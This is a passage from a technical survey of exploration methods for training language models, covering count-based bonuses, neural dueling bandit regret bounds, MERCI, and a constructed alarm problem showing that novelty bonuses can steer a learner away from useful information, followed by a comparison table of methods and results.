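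The proof relies on a property of very wide networks, which can fit the data while their weights barely move, so a linear approximation around the initial weights stays accurate. For a network with m neurons per layer, the error in a predicted reward gap after t rounds is at most γ_t · w plus a term proportional to

m^(−1/6) · t^(4/3),

leaving out a logarithm and factors for depth and regularisation. The regret bound needs this term to be about 1/T. That requires m to be around T^14, or 10^42 neurons per layer for 1,000 rounds. A 7-billion-parameter language model typically has hidden states of about 4,096 numbers.

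The regret is at most about κ · d̃ · √T, where the effective dimension d̃ is the logarithm of a determinant built from the gradients of all available pairs. The bound guarantees a shrinking average loss only when d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues also assume that the matrix of inner products between all responses in all rounds is invertible. Taken literally, this means that the same prompt and response can't appear together in two rounds.

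The algorithm chooses from a finite list of responses and was tested on synthetic problems. However, it avoids the usual search for the pair of policies whose comparison is most uncertain, because it fixes one response before applying optimism to the other. A developer could try the same rule on a language model with a short list of candidate responses, but without the guarantee.

### Counting final answers

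Counts become practical again when many different texts lead to the same short answer. Song and colleagues train models on mathematics problems with the bonus

b(x, a) = min{ 1, 1/√N(x, a) },

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given the final answer a to problem x. Even with a large number of samples, they found fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average. A program decides whether two answers are mathematically equivalent and whether they are correct, so these experiments use checkable answers and no human preferences.

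The table shows average accuracy on four test sets with one attempt per problem, at each method's best point during training.

| Model and training problems | No bonus | Count bonus | Count bonus minus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, easy | 23.1% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, medium | 21.8% | 21.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, easy | 38.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medium | 40.3% | 39.7% | 41.9% |

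The ordinary bonus helped the models solve more training problems but lowered test accuracy in three of the four cases. A count bonus shrinks slowly because averaging out noise in a reward takes many trials. Here one check is enough to know that an answer is wrong, but the bonus keeps rewarding it. Subtracting a constant from the bonus solves this. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward for its first few appearances and a penalty after its fourth.

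Human labels are noisy, so the slow decay would suit them better. But a response to "Write a poem about rain" has no final answer to count, and Song and colleagues limit their method to problems with a manageable number of checkable outcomes.

Their theory shows that a short list of answers alone isn't enough. With K possible reasoning texts and m answers, any algorithm can have regret of order min{T, K} if very few of the texts lead to the right answer. The regret falls to √(mT log T) if the learner can identify which texts lead to an answer after seeing that answer once. Under a weaker version of this assumption, the learner can exclude only some of the texts that lead to answers it has already seen. If a share p of all texts leads to the best answer, finding that answer can then take on the order of 1/p tries, as in the earlier problem with two responses.

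### Counting along a chain of reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, apply the coin-flip method to the hidden state at every token, again on problems with checkable answers. Their method, MERCI, gives a response of l tokens the bonus

B = √( (1/l) · Σ 1/N(s_i) ),

where s_i is the text up to token i and the sum covers the tokens that survive several filters.

The formula relies on transitions in text generation being known, which leaves only the rewards uncertain. If the errors at different steps are independent, the variance of the total reward is the sum of the variances at each step, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. With a variance of 1 at each of 100 tokens, the total has a standard deviation of 10, while adding up the 100 standard deviations would give 100.

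In these problems, however, the reward arrives only at the end, so every earlier token has a known reward of zero. Those tokens have no reward uncertainty to add up, so MERCI uses the novelty of the text instead.

The filters keep only the most novel tokens in each response, and only where several are adjacent. They also exclude irrelevant material, such as Python code in responses to problems the model has to solve without running programs. The coin-flip network had rated such code as highly novel.

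Adding MERCI to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics test sets from 40.5% to 42.2%, and adding it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%. In a test on writing database queries of an unfamiliar type, MERCI raised GRPO's accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%. With 16 attempts per query, the starting model had a success rate of 94.6%. Training with GRPO lowered this to 82.9% without the bonus and 85.6% with it, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

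### When novelty pays better than information

A count bonus can also steer a learner away from information it needs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The learner starts by choosing one of two permanent modes. Inspect mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play mode doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours with known probabilities.

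There are four possible observations, and the bonus for seeing one is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has appeared before. After inspection, almost every observation is the same, so the total bonus over 64 steps is at most about 16. In play mode, a learner that uses both buttons equally often sees all four observations regularly and earns about 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection.

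Yet inspecting the machine gives a learner strictly more information than watching its display. Inspection reveals the probabilities, which the learner can use to simulate the display. If it only watches the display and no alarm has sounded, it can't tell whether one will sound later or never, however long it waits.

This is a constructed problem, and its policies maximise only the bonus. But similar cases occurred in the language-model experiments, where RepExp scored the incoherent responses as novel and MERCI's bonus rewarded the irrelevant code. A classical count bonus is safer because it counts trials of an action whose reward is unknown, so each trial reduces an uncertainty that matters for the next choice.

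Rewarding surprising observations fails on the alarm problem in the same way. Rewarding the total information gained about which world is real, without discounting later gains, works if there are finitely many possible worlds and the learner gives each some initial probability. For preference learning, this is a reason to reward disagreement between reward models rather than novelty in the hidden states. An ensemble of reward models can stop disagreeing about nonsense once the labels show that people dislike it, even if each new piece of nonsense looks different.

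| Method | What replaces the known feature map | Guarantee | Main measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPO | Coin-flip counts from a fixed model's last hidden state | √T regret if the reward is linear in known features | 26.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.2% for DPO (Zephyr-7B) |
| DEPO | 512 features from a frozen model's averaged hidden states | Regret e^(O(S)) · d√T, plus a √T term, if the reward is linear in these features | 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1% for DPO (Llama-3-8B) |
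| RepExp | Similar features, compared only within a batch | None for training a full language model | 80 attempts match GRPO's 256 on AIME 2024 (checkable answers) |
| Double Thompson sampling | Epistemic neural network | None for language models | Far fewer labels than passive exploration, with a fixed language model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement among 100 ensemble members | None | Under 20,000 labels match 200,000 offline (simulated rater) |
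| NDB-UCB | Gradients at the initial weights | Regret κd̃√T for extremely wide networks | Synthetic problems only |
| Song and colleagues | Final answers | Regret √(mT log T) if one answer identifies all texts leading to it | Accuracy up by 1.0 to 2.5 points (checkable answers) |
| MERCI | Coin-flip counts from the hidden state at every token | Bound on value uncertainty with known transitions, but none on regret | Average accuracy up by 1.7 to 2.7 points in mathematics (checkable answers) |
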